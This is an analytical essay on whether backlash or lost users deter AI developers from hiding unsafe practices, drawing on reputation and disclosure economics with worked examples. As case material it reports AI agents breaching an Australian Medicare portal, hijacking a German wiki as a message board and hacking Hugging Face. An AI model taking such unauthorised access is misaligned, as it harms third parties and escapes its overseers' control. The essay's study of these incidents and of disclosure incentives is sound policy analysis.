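# Whether public backlash or loss of users can deter AI developers from concealing unsafe practices

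## What concealment means and who could punish it

AI companies usually learn about faults in their systems before anyone else, and they often decide when to tell the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that takes actions over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line) broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending for an internal test. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but the company did not email the agency that runs the portal until 10 September. The agent had reached non-public files, though OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia's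 own systems had missed the intrusion.

Nobody outside OpenAI could object during those weeks, and that is the difficulty with relying on public pressure to keep AI developers honest. People who dislike how a company behaves can cancel a subscription, complain, campaign or ask a regulator to act. These reactions may hurt the company badly without making it more open, because a company that fears a backlash may either give up the unsafe practice or keep quiet about it.

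### Concealing and not noticing

Concealment means withholding, delaying or misstating information about a risk or practice that the company already knows about. A company withholds information when it tells nobody outside about, for example, a test result or an incident log. It delays when it discloses information later than it could have. Misstating includes both false claims and true ones trimmed to mislead. A company can also withhold information by silencing its staff through contracts, threats of dismissal or quiet pressure on anyone who looks disloyal. Because this restricts other people's speech, it makes outsiders less likely ever to learn what the company knows.

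Delay is the hardest of these to judge, since a company can have decent reasons for it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". Publishing the details of a security hole before it is closed can also help other intruders. OpenAI's written policy allows for this with a "Slow Track" for publishing cases that affect third parties, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. But these are much stronger reasons for not telling the public than for not telling the victim, who could have taken the portal offline. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it is better to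 inform people even with partial information. Outsiders can establish when a delay occurred far more easily than why, and the definition above doesn't require a bad motive, so a month of careful checking counts as delay.

A misstatement can be hard to distinguish from careless drafting. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) first said that a data breach had affected users of the company's API, the interface through which programmers connect their own software to its models. About three weeks later, OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users. It said that it had identified and notified everyone affected at the same time, in its original outreach. If so, the first version of the post disclosed less than the company knew. That may have been a drafting error, and the people with most at stake had heard directly from OpenAI.

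A developer that has not noticed a problem is not concealing it. Tom's Hardware counted 84 days between the agent's first access to the Medicare portal and OpenAI's email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date OpenAI found the breach. If that is right, OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 of those days, and only the remaining 30 were delay. Poor monitoring, not concealment, also explains why OpenAI was slow to notice that it had been losing some business customers' audit logs (the records of who did what in an account) from November 2025. According to a technical report on its status page, a wrong setting caused the loss, its alarms did not detect the fault, and it learned of the loss from a customer in February 2026.

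OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old test and training runs, and by October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on that kind of review, according to Information Age. A company that expects heavy punishment for whatever it finds has a reason to skip such reviews, which would leave it with nothing to conceal but make the public no safer.

### Who can see what

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to a declining firm or organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. Exit is easy and quiet, but the firm learns from it only that something is wrong, whereas people who take the trouble to complain can explain why. Exit can weaken voice when the customers who care most about quality leave first, because the firm loses the people who could have pointed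 out the fault. The two can also work together, as in East Germany in 1989, where mass emigration helped prompt those who stayed to protest.

Hirschman's scheme begins when people notice that quality has fallen. Concealment makes the decline harder to see, so it matters what each possible punisher can observe.

| Who | What they can observe | Exit | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual users | The product's answers, news coverage, notices about their own data | Cancel or switch | Complaints, petitions, campaigns |
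| Business customers | Their own logs, contracts and service faults | Let the contract lapse | Negotiation, demands for audits |
| Staff | Internal tests, incident records and decisions, within the limits of their own team | Resign | Objections inside the company, reports to journalists or officials |
| Investors | Accounts, growth figures, private briefings | Sell, or refuse new money | Votes and board seats |
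| Press | Leaks, documents, traces on public websites | Hardly any | Publication |
| Regulators | What the law makes companies report, and what officials demand | Little, unless the state is also a customer | Questions, orders, fines |

Users are the largest of these groups and see the least of what developers do. The Medicare agent ran on an internal model in an internal test, and a subscriber could have used ChatGPT every day that summer without seeing any sign of it. Economists call a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it a credence good, and the safety of an AI developer's conduct fits that description well. Users who want to leave also need an acceptable alternative. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* cites a Pew finding that half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and also a 20-year-old student who feels she has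 to learn to use it, even against her own ethics, to stay competitive in the job market. Such dislike can last for years without anyone cancelling a subscription. It can also lead to public opposition instead. Axios cites a CNBC count of 48 data-centre projects, worth over $150 billion, that opponents and other obstacles blocked or delayed in 2025. However, those fights were about data centres that people could see coming, not about anything a company had hidden.

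Business customers have better monitoring tools, as the missing audit logs show, but those tools cover only their own accounts. A bank that buys access to a model can tell when its records have gaps, but it can't see what the developer's agents do during training.

Staff know far more than customers about a developer's practices, though rarely everything, and they risk the most by using what they know. Unlike a customer, who risks little by complaining, an employee who complains may look disloyal to a manager, and fear of this keeps some of the most committed people silent.

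Journalists have little right to see inside AI companies, so they depend on leaks or luck. In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, after Reuters reported that a swarm of those agents had hijacked a German site (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026). Regulators sometimes know what the public does not, because a company can report an incident to them without disclosing it publicly. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when the report had arrived, Fortune (2026) reported.

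The table leaves out many of the people an accident could hurt. Australians who depend on Medicare may not be customers, investors or employees of OpenAI, in which case harm to them is third-party harm. They have no business, money or labor to withdraw, so they can only speak out, and only after somebody tells them what happened.

### When hiding pays

Suppose a company finds that one of its practices is unsafe. If it discloses the problem, it must stop the practice and loses D, the disclosure penalty, through departing users, bad press and attention from officials. If it hides the problem, it keeps gaining B, the value of continuing the practice while it stays hidden, which might be revenue or a faster release than a rival's. With probability p, the detection probability, someone else exposes the problem. The company then loses D anyway, plus C, the cover-up penalty that people impose because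 it hid the problem.

On average, then, disclosing yields −D and hiding yields B − p(D + C). Disclosure is the better choice only when

p(D + C) > D + B

In this simple expected-value sketch, suppose that D = 10 and B = 0, so the practice brings in nothing extra and the company only wants to avoid embarrassment. If the chance of detection is one half, the cover-up penalty C must exceed 10, the same size as the loss from disclosure. At p = 0.2, it must exceed 40. If the practice also has some value, with B = 5 and p still 0.2, C must exceed 65. Even when exposure is certain (p = 1), C must exceed B, so a company that knows the truth will come out may still gain by waiting if the practice is profitable enough in the meantime and the public forgives the delay.

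If the public grows angrier about the unsafe practice itself but no angrier about cover-ups, D rises and C stays the same. Each extra unit of D adds one unit to the loss from disclosing but only p units to the expected loss from hiding, so hiding becomes more attractive whenever p is below 1. With p = 0.2, B = 0 and C = 50, a company facing D = 10 expects to lose 12 by hiding and 10 by disclosing, so it discloses. If D doubles to 20, the company expects to lose 14 by hiding and 20 by disclosing, so it hides. To cancel this effect at p = 0.2, C would have to rise by four times as much as D.

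A high D may still deter a company from starting the practice. That effect is also weak when detection is unlikely, because a company that plans to hide the practice multiplies D by p when it weighs the risk. Axios suggests that AI developers may come to regret neglecting public opinion once they have shareholders who expect revenue growth every quarter. That may be true, but nervous shareholders would increase a company's losses from confessing as well as from being discovered.

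Nobody knows how large p is in practice, and a company's decision depends on its own guess. The Medicare case suggests that p is low for incidents of its type. Information Age reported that Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach might not have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. The sketch treats a company as a single decision-maker, but the executive who would take the blame for an admission may have left before anyone uncovers the secret. It also ignores any credit a company might earn for candour and assumes that both penalties are known in advance. A company that values its good name for its own sake, or whose managers think concealment is wrong, will disclose in cases where the inequality fails.

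### Three answers

Some people hold that market discipline is enough. AI companies sell subscriptions that customers can cancel, and they want the confidence of large businesses and future shareholders. Secrets leak through staff, logs and victims, and a firm that means to be in business for decades has far more to lose from a reputation for lying than from any single admission. On this view, C in the condition is very large and p is larger than it looks. Defenders can point out that OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, about a breach that nobody there had noticed. The example is imperfect because outsiders were already watching the company closely. OpenAI found the breach in a review that followed revelations that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*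 (2026).

Others think only legal duties work, because customers cannot punish practices they don't know about, third parties are not customers and so cannot leave, and public anger rises and falls with the news, whereas a statute can set a deadline and a penalty in advance. After the Hugging Face attack, US congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory independent safety testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents (The National, 2026). Fortune noted that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, while the European Union's AI Act requires serious ones to be reported to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting. A fine for failing to report adds to C, but the company still multiplies C by the chance of being found out, which may not rise unless the law also gives officials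 a way to investigate.

The remaining answer is that backlash works once someone else supplies the information. Journalists, outside testers or former employees can investigate on users' behalf, and each disclosure gives other companies more reason to expect that their own secrets will come out. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this idea as a game. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025), also a game-theoretic study, found that media which investigate developers can bring about safe development, and adoption by users who trust it, even without effective regulators. On this view, the public is already angry enough, and p is the quantity to raise. The models leave open how often journalists can get the facts. OpenAI's agents wrote their messages on a wiki that others could read, but the record of what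 they did to the Medicare portal was in OpenAI's own logs and on a government server where nobody had noticed it.

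## Economic models of reputation

The case for market discipline assumes that companies want to protect their reputations. Since the 1970s, economists have studied when that motive is enough to keep a seller honest, mostly with used cars and household goods in mind. It depends on how much profit the seller expects from future customers and how likely those customers are to find out that it cheated them.

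### Hidden quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes what can happen when only the seller knows how good a product is. Buyers of used cars cannot tell the good ones from the bad ("lemons"), so both sell at the same price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale then gets worse, buyers offer less, and more owners decide not to sell.

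In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. At a price of 1, though, only the owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price, and nobody trades.

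"The Market for 'Lemons'" by George Akerlof describes a used-car market in which buyers can't judge quality before they buy. A seller who improves quality in such a market raises the average for everyone and keeps little of the reward. An AI developer that spends two extra months on safety tests is in much the same position if customers can't tell those tests from a rival's assurances. But the car owners in Akerlof's model have no later customers to lose, whereas AI companies want people to renew their subscriptions every month or year.

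### What a reputation must be worth

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, and Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, studied sellers who depend on repeat business. In Klein and Leffler's model, repeat business is the only reason to be honest, because no court enforces promises and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers can't judge quality before they pay, but they learn it afterwards, tell one another at no cost, and never again buy from a seller who cheats.

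Even then, the threat of leaving may not work. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the seller earns no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. An honest seller has to earn a margin above cost, which Klein and Leffler compared to "protection money" that buyers pay for good behaviour.

Suppose a seller earns a margin of m per period, can save s by cheating for one period, and faces an interest rate of r per period. Earning m in every future period is worth m/r today. If buyers always find out, cheating brings in s and costs m/r, so the seller stays honest when m is at least rs. Shapiro (1980) reached the same rule in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, the working paper behind the 1983 article: the premium for quality equals the interest rate times the cost a seller could save by supplying the worst product allowed.

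Now let p be the chance that buyers find out in the period when the seller cheats. The expected loss shrinks to p times m/r, and the seller stays honest only when

m ≥ rs/p

Shapiro made this adjustment too, for qualities that buyers may fail to observe, and gave safety features as an example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. The condition in the previous section took the penalties for admitting and for hiding a problem as given. Here the penalty is all the seller's future profit, so its size depends on the business.

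With s = 5, the margin needed for honesty is:

| Interest rate per period | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| r = 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| r = 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

At r = 0.1, if buyers always catch cheating, a seller has reason to stay honest as long as honest business earns at least a tenth as much per period as cheating would save in one period. If buyers catch cheating only one time in ten, honest business must earn at least as much per period as cheating would save.

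Anything that makes future profit count for less has the same effect as a higher r, including a race between developers. Suppose a company has a 30% chance in each period of losing its market to a rival, however it behaves. An interest rate of 0.1 then works like a rate of about 0.57, and the margin needed at p = 0.1 rises from 5 to about 29. A race can also raise s, since a company gains more by skipping a test when a week's delay could lose it the lead. An executive who expects to leave in two years may have a high r even if the shareholders do not.

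Klein and Leffler also considered what happens when everyone knows a seller's last day in business. The seller will cheat on that day because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and pay no premium for the last period, which removes the seller's reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. If the end date is uncertain, reputation can still keep the seller honest. Nobody knows when an AI company will make its last sale, so this incentive seems unlikely to disappear completely. However, a developer that privately expected a future system to make its present customers unimportant would have reason to act as if its last sale were near.

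In the formula, a lapse that nobody notices at the time stays secret for good. But AI companies keep logs and their staff change jobs, so an incident can come out years later. If the chance of exposure is also 0.1 in every later period, the margin needed to deter a single lapse falls from 5 to about 0.9 (with r = 0.1). For a continuing practice, the margin needed is still 5, because the company collects s again in each period until someone exposes the practice. That margin is lower if the chance of exposure grows as evidence accumulates.

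### When the seller influences the news

So far we have treated p as fixed, but a company that conceals something is trying to lower it. *Censorship and Reputation* (Hauser, 2023) models a firm that can spend money on quality, hiding bad news, or both. Buyers know that the firm can hide bad news but never see what it has hidden. When hiding bad news is cheap compared with improving the product, the firm never invests in quality, and its reputation eventually disappears because buyers understand its incentives. Hauser gives tobacco, sugar and fossil fuel companies as cases where suppressing research cost much less than developing a harmless product.

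When hiding bad news costs somewhat more than maintaining quality, a firm can have reason to keep quality high, because doing so saves it from repeatedly paying to suppress bad news. Hauser found that making concealment impossible can work less well than making it moderately expensive, because early bad news may damage a firm's reputation so badly that it stops trying to improve. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009) showed in *Reputation for Quality* that when buyers learn through bad news, firms with a good reputation have the strongest incentive to invest. A developer that the public already distrusts has less reputation to protect, and so less reason to invest.

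For AI developers, then, much depends on how hard it is to hide information. Leaving an internal test result out of a public report takes almost no effort. Keeping dozens of employees quiet about it for years is harder and may fail. In Hauser's model, the firm is never punished for hiding things because what it hides never comes out, but a penalty for exposed cover-ups would work much like a higher cost of hiding.

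A clean public record can overstate a company's honesty, because undetected lies don't count against it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, modelled a seller of refurbished phones with a public honesty score. Admitting a fault raises the score and a detected lie lowers it, but an undetected lie leaves it unchanged. Under their updating rule, a seller that lies about half its faulty phones, with buyers detecting one lie in ten, settles at a score of about 0.91 out of 1, although its true honesty rate is 0.5. The seller's gain from managing its score disappears if buyers know the detection rate and correct for it. AI customers don't know that rate, and the companies that could supply it have a reason to withhold it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume that buyers take the score at face value, so their model isn't evidence of how many real customers would.

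### Safety as a credence good

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers discover a product's quality by using it. Economists call such products, like wine, experience goods. The safety practices in the previous section are credence goods, which stay hard to judge even after use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two uses of the term "credence good". In the first, a car owner can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. In the second, a shopper who buys tuna labelled dolphin-friendly cannot tell how it was caught, even after eating it. AI development practices resemble the second case, so the probability that ordinary use will reveal an unsafe practice is close to zero. The usefulness of an AI's answers is much closer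 to an experience good, whose quality buyers learn through use, so reputation can give developers the usual incentive to maintain it.

Dulleck and colleagues tested the car-repair type in an experiment with 936 participants. Sellers learned which of two qualities a buyer needed and could supply too little, supply too much or overcharge. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to how well the market worked. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers still often supplied too little. A liability rule that stopped them from doing so made a large difference. Earlier experiments on experience goods by Huck, Lünser and Tyran had found that both reputation and competition improved quality.

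The experiment differs considerably from the AI market. Buyers could track only their own dealings with sellers and had no journalists or reviewers to help them. The liability rule also made it impossible for sellers to provide too little, which no actual law achieves. But reputation had little effect even though buyers could tell when a seller had failed to solve their problem. Customers of an AI company usually learn less than that about how it trains and tests its systems.

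### Risks that customers don't pay for

Even fully informed customers would have limited reason to punish a developer for a risk that falls mostly on others. In Klein and Leffler's model, the person who suffers from bad quality also decides whether to buy again. In a case like the Medicare breach, the people harmed and the people deciding whether to keep subscribing can be different. A subscriber outside Australia, for example, is not harmed by the breach.

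Catastrophic risk creates a different problem, because customers may be among the victims and still have no selfish reason to switch. A global disaster caused by an AI system would affect people whichever vendor they had chosen. Suppose a developer has a million equal customers and a practice that adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster. Even if that risk shrank in proportion to the developer's sales, one customer's departure would lower it by only one in a billion. The customer would bear the full burden of switching but share the tiny benefit with everyone alive. Greenhouse gas emissions pose the same problem, and few companies choose a supplier mainly for its effect on the climate.

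People sometimes boycott a company because they think it has behaved badly, without calculating whether their own departure will matter. A developer that fears a boycott therefore has future profits at stake. But this fear depends on moral anger spreading widely and lasting, and such anger is less dependable than a buyer's wish to avoid a product that breaks.

Some catastrophic risks may also show up as ordinary faults. An agent that diverts a customer's computing power to unauthorised tasks runs up the customer's bill, and this may also be an early sign that its developer cannot control it. A customer who complains about the bill is therefore pressing for a fix that also protects other people. But customers press only for fixes to faults that they notice and pay for, and the bill gives them no reason to ask what the developer's most capable unreleased model did in a test.

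### Customers who stay and rivals who share the blame

Klein and Leffler assume that every customer leaves a firm that cheats, but many AI customers would find leaving expensive. A business that has built its software around one developer's model has to rewrite and retest it before switching. If only a share f of the profit is at risk, the condition becomes m ≥ rs/(pf). With s = 5, r = 0.1 and p = 0.1, exposure that drives away a fifth of the business (f = 0.2) deters cheating only if the margin is at least 25.

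When a developer has few rivals, unhappy customers have fewer places to go, which lowers f, but the developer can also charge more, which raises m and gives it more to lose. Whether market concentration encourages honesty therefore depends on which effect is larger. A company with high margins and customers who could leave within a week would be the easiest to discipline.

Customers also have little reason to switch if they suspect every developer of the same thing. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, published 1996) explains how such suspicion can sustain itself. Outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they judge members partly by how the group has behaved. If a brief temptation leads many members to cheat, their damaged records leave them with less to gain from honesty, and they go on cheating. Newcomers are then distrusted because of what earlier members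 did. If the distrust lasts long enough, newcomers also have too little to gain from honesty, and their cheating prolongs the distrust. In Tirole's example, the damage is permanent and a short crackdown does not undo it, but he does not present this as a general result.

The theory only partly fits AI companies. They are few and well known, so the public can blame a particular company more easily than it can blame one of the minor officials Tirole had in mind. But outsiders see companies' internal safety practices least clearly, so they are most likely to judge those practices by their opinion of the industry. An honest developer may then lose customers over a rival's scandal and get little credit for its own restraint. Shared blame also gives companies a reason to police one another. Akerlof expected private institutions to develop for this sort of purpose and warned that they could concentrate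 power.

Tirole applied the same reasoning inside a firm. A car buyer never learns which worker fitted the brakes, but workers still take care because the firm might dismiss them if they don't. This threat deters careless employees, but it works badly when senior managers chose the unsafe practice themselves, since they also decide whom to dismiss.

### What large future profits can do

In the AI market, reputation is most likely to deter concealment when the customers are businesses. They buy repeatedly and on a large scale, they can test a model on their own tasks before renewing a contract, and they lose money when it fails. For faults that appear in those tests, p may be close to 1. At p = 0.9, with s = 5 and r = 0.1, a margin of about 0.56 is enough to deter concealment. A developer that hid frequent crashes or leaks of client data from these customers could expect to lose more than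 it gained, so even managers who did not value honesty would have reason to disclose them.

Klein and Leffler also noted that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium, because the future sales it could lose are larger than today's. If margins grow by 5% per period, the margin needed at r = 0.1 and p = 0.1 falls from 5 to about 2.4. Investors in AI companies generally hope for faster growth than that, so a developer that earns little now may still have a great deal to lose.

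Suppose a developer expects future profits worth 1,000 times what it would save by skipping a safety test. If exposure would destroy the business, a one in 1,000 chance of exposure is enough to deter it. If exposure would cost only 2% of those profits, the chance has to be at least one in 20. Showing that large future profits deter concealment therefore requires evidence that many customers leave when they learn of a hidden practice, and that the practice has a fair chance of being exposed. Larger expected profits also raise the reward for reaching the market first, so they can increase the gain from skipping the test as well as the loss from exposure.

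Shapiro found that a minimum quality standard reduces the premium needed to deter cheating, because it limits how much a seller can save by cutting quality. If a required set of safety tests reduced the saving, s, from 5 to 2, the margin needed at r = 0.1 and p = 0.1 would also fall from 5 to 2. However, Shapiro's model assumes that sellers always obey the standard, whereas an AI developer could skip the required tests and conceal that too.

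## Economic models of disclosure and silence

In reputation models, customers punish a company after they learn that it cheated. They could also punish it for saying nothing, if they took silence as a sign of bad news. A company would then gain nothing by hiding a poor test result, even if no journalist or employee ever exposed it. Economists showed in 1981 that this can happen, and later models explain why companies still withhold so much.

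### Silence as bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say as little as he likes, but he may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because if there were seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst that his words allow, so he does best to give the exact number.

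Suppose that AI companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its score and can prove it at no cost, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If no company publishes its score, customers assume each one scores 50, the average, so the companies above 50 gain by publishing. The companies still silent then score between 0 and 50, so customers assume they score 25, and those above 25 publish too. Customers' estimate of the remaining silent companies then falls to 12.5, and this process, which economists call unraveling, continues down to 0.

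Unraveling doesn't depend on repeat business. Grossman assumed a single seller who would never deal with the same buyers again, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading them. A company with no rivals, or one close to its last sale, would still have to disclose.

A developer's statements have to be checkable, though. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's assurance that its model is safe resembles the doctor's claim. A score on a named test is closer to the diamond's weight, but only if outsiders can run the test. They can't do that on a model that the company uses only internally.

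Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about his product. He pointed out that the result holds only under a demanding condition: buyers must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considered buyers who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the least favorable one he reported.

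Developers can make the same kind of selection in a system card, the report on testing and risks that they publish with a model. Suppose a developer runs 100 evaluations, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishes only the ten best. Those ten average about 95, while all 100 average 50. The buyers in Milgrom's model would know that the other 90 results exist and discount the published ones. Users of AI products seldom know which evaluations exist or how many a company ran, so they could easily mistake a mediocre developer for an excellent one.

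### When outsiders don't know what the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts whose release would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. The answer is that outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, because a manager with no news can't prove it (Smith, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Stanford). Companies with bad news can therefore hide among those with nothing to report.

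Suppose that only half of the AI companies know their own score. Those that know it stay silent if it falls below some threshold T. A company scoring exactly T must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so customers must value silence at T. Out of every 100 companies, 50 don't know their score, and these average 50. Of the 50 that do know, T/2 score below T, and these average T/2. The average quality of the silent companies is therefore

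T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) / (50 + T/2)

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, which gives T ≈ 41.4. If 90 of the 100 companies know their score, ten uninformed companies average 50, and 0.9T informed ones stay silent. The equation becomes

T = (10 × 50 + 0.9T × T/2) / (10 + 0.9T)

or 0.45T² + 10T − 500 = 0, and T falls to about 24. In general, if a share u of companies is uninformed, T = 100√u/(1 + √u).

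| Companies that know their score | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of silent companies that are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49 | 3% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A company that scores 5 and stays silent passes for a 41 when half the industry is uninformed, and for a 9 when almost every company is informed.

Which row of the table applies to a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) depends on the subject. Specialists can be fairly sure that such a company has checked whether its model helps people make biological weapons, so they should suspect the worst if it publishes nothing about that. An incident like the Medicare breach belongs in the top row. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI had reason to think there was something to report, so the company lost almost nothing by staying silent.

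Requiring a developer to list the evaluations it has completed could lower its disclosure threshold, even if outsiders saw none of the results. Customers who had put the chance that the developer knew its score at 50% might now put it at 99%, and the threshold would drop from 41 to 9. A list of planned tests would not help with unplanned incidents. The calculation also assumes that customers know roughly how many companies are informed and draw the right conclusion from silence. Experiments can test whether real people do so.

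A firm that delays disclosure can benefit from the same uncertainty. *Not Only What But also When* models a manager who may or may not have information and can choose when to release it. In that model, the market interprets later disclosures more favourably. Managers who care most about the short-term share price, for example because they are about to issue new shares, are more likely to disclose early. A developer should benefit less from waiting if outsiders can later establish when it learned of a problem, as they did in the Medicare case.

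### When disclosure is costly

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model gives a different reason for silence. Everyone knows that the company has the information, but publishing it has a cost, c. Suppose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and companies scoring below T stay silent. Customers value each silent company at the group's average, T/2, while a company scoring T gets T − c if it publishes. These values are equal when T = 2c. If the cost is 10, every company scoring below 20 stays silent, and customers value each of them at 10. Once the cost reaches 50, no company publishes.

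AI companies cite trade secrets and misuse as reasons to limit disclosure. A detailed report could show rivals how a company trains its models, or show criminals how a tester got past a model's safeguards. Both are good reasons to leave out methods but weaker reasons to leave out results, because a developer can report that its model failed a test without explaining how to make it fail.

The disclosure cost in Verrecchia's model is the same for every company, an assumption that Smith notes critics have often questioned. The risk that disclosure leads to misuse probably depends on the result disclosed. Criminals gain little from a report that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but they may learn which model to use from a report that it can. A developer that cites misuse as its reason for silence is therefore more likely to have bad news.

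The model also assumes that customers know the true cost of publishing. If they don't, a company has a reason to exaggerate it. Suppose publishing costs 10 but customers believe that it costs 30. They expect every company scoring below 60 to stay silent, so they value silence at 30. A company scoring 35 would get only 25 after costs by publishing, so it stays silent, although it would have published if customers had known the true cost. A company can exaggerate the cost by claiming that some detail is commercially sensitive or dangerous, which outsiders can hardly check without seeing the detail.

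Companies as a group also gain nothing from publishing, because disclosure helps customers tell good companies from bad ones but leaves the average score at 50. When publishing costs 10, four in five companies publish, so the industry spends an average of 8 per company without changing its average valuation. Smith observes that a firm in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Developers therefore have some reason to welcome an industry custom of publishing little, even though each would like to announce its own good results.

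None of these models explains why companies voluntarily publish bad news, but Smith points to evidence that managers forecast poor results more often than the models predict. These managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they wait. Both motives could apply to an AI developer, and a company that expects its secrets to leak has more reason to act on them.

### The incentive not to test

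A developer has to pay for safety tests and can choose not to run them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to do. They found that firms have less reason to test when the law makes them publish whatever they learn.

For example, suppose that on the scale from 0 to 100, half of the companies have tested and publication is voluntary. A company that doesn't test stays silent and gets 41.4. A company that tests publishes its score if it is above 41.4 and otherwise stays silent, so it gets 58.6 on average. A company will therefore pay up to the difference, 17.2, for the test.

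Now suppose that companies must publish every test result. Customers no longer suspect a silent company of hiding a bad score, so they value an untested company at 50. A company that tests is valued at its score, and scores also average 50. Testing therefore gains a company nothing on average, because it can no longer hide a bad score and no longer needs a score to avoid suspicion.

This sketch overstates the effect, because in it the company uses the test result only to impress customers. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms still gain from testing under a mandatory disclosure rule, since they can adjust their prices to the risk. A developer can also fix a fault that testing reveals, or avoid releasing a model that would embarrass it later.

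Many developers will also suspect the result before they test. Polinsky and Shavell noted that if firms differ in what they already believe, customers will treat a decision not to test as bad news. That would restore some of the pressure, but only if customers knew that the test existed and that the company had skipped it. AI users rarely know either, and the same is true of log reviews like the one that uncovered the Medicare breach.

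### Voluntary disclosure, mandatory disclosure and liability

If what companies know is held fixed, mandatory disclosure is better for customers because they see bad results as well as good ones. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, voluntary disclosure can be better overall because more firms test their products, and some find good results they would otherwise have missed. Customers then buy safe products they would have avoided. Which rule is better overall depends on the costs of testing and the value of the additional good results, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines the answer.

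Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, favored mandatory disclosure for sellers because, in that model, sellers who may stay silent spend too much on investigating what they sell. Polinsky and Shavell expected firms to test too little under a mandatory rule, because a firm usually captures only part of what information is worth to its customers (exactly half, in their example with a straight-line demand curve). Letting firms stay silent can partly make up for this. Bar-Gill and Porat (2020), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, found that mandatory disclosure also falls short of the ideal when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate, as AI developers usually do about their own models.

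In Polinsky and Shavell's model, however, all of the harm falls on customers. Voluntary disclosure has the advantage of getting more good news to buyers, but that does little for a hospital patient whose records an AI agent might expose. People outside the market mainly need to hear the bad news, or to have the company act on it. These third parties may be safer under a voluntary rule that encourages testing, provided developers privately fix the faults they find. But if developers hide the results and change nothing, a mandatory rule is better for third parties, even with fewer tests.

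A government could avoid the trade-off by requiring companies to run the tests as well as publish the results. Polinsky and Shavell agreed that mandatory disclosure would be best if the state could regulate testing perfectly, but they doubted that regulators know enough. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire but not for toxic smoke. A list of required AI evaluations would have similar gaps, and more would appear as models gained new abilities. The state must also be able to discover results that a company didn't report, which may take subpoenas and testimony under oath.

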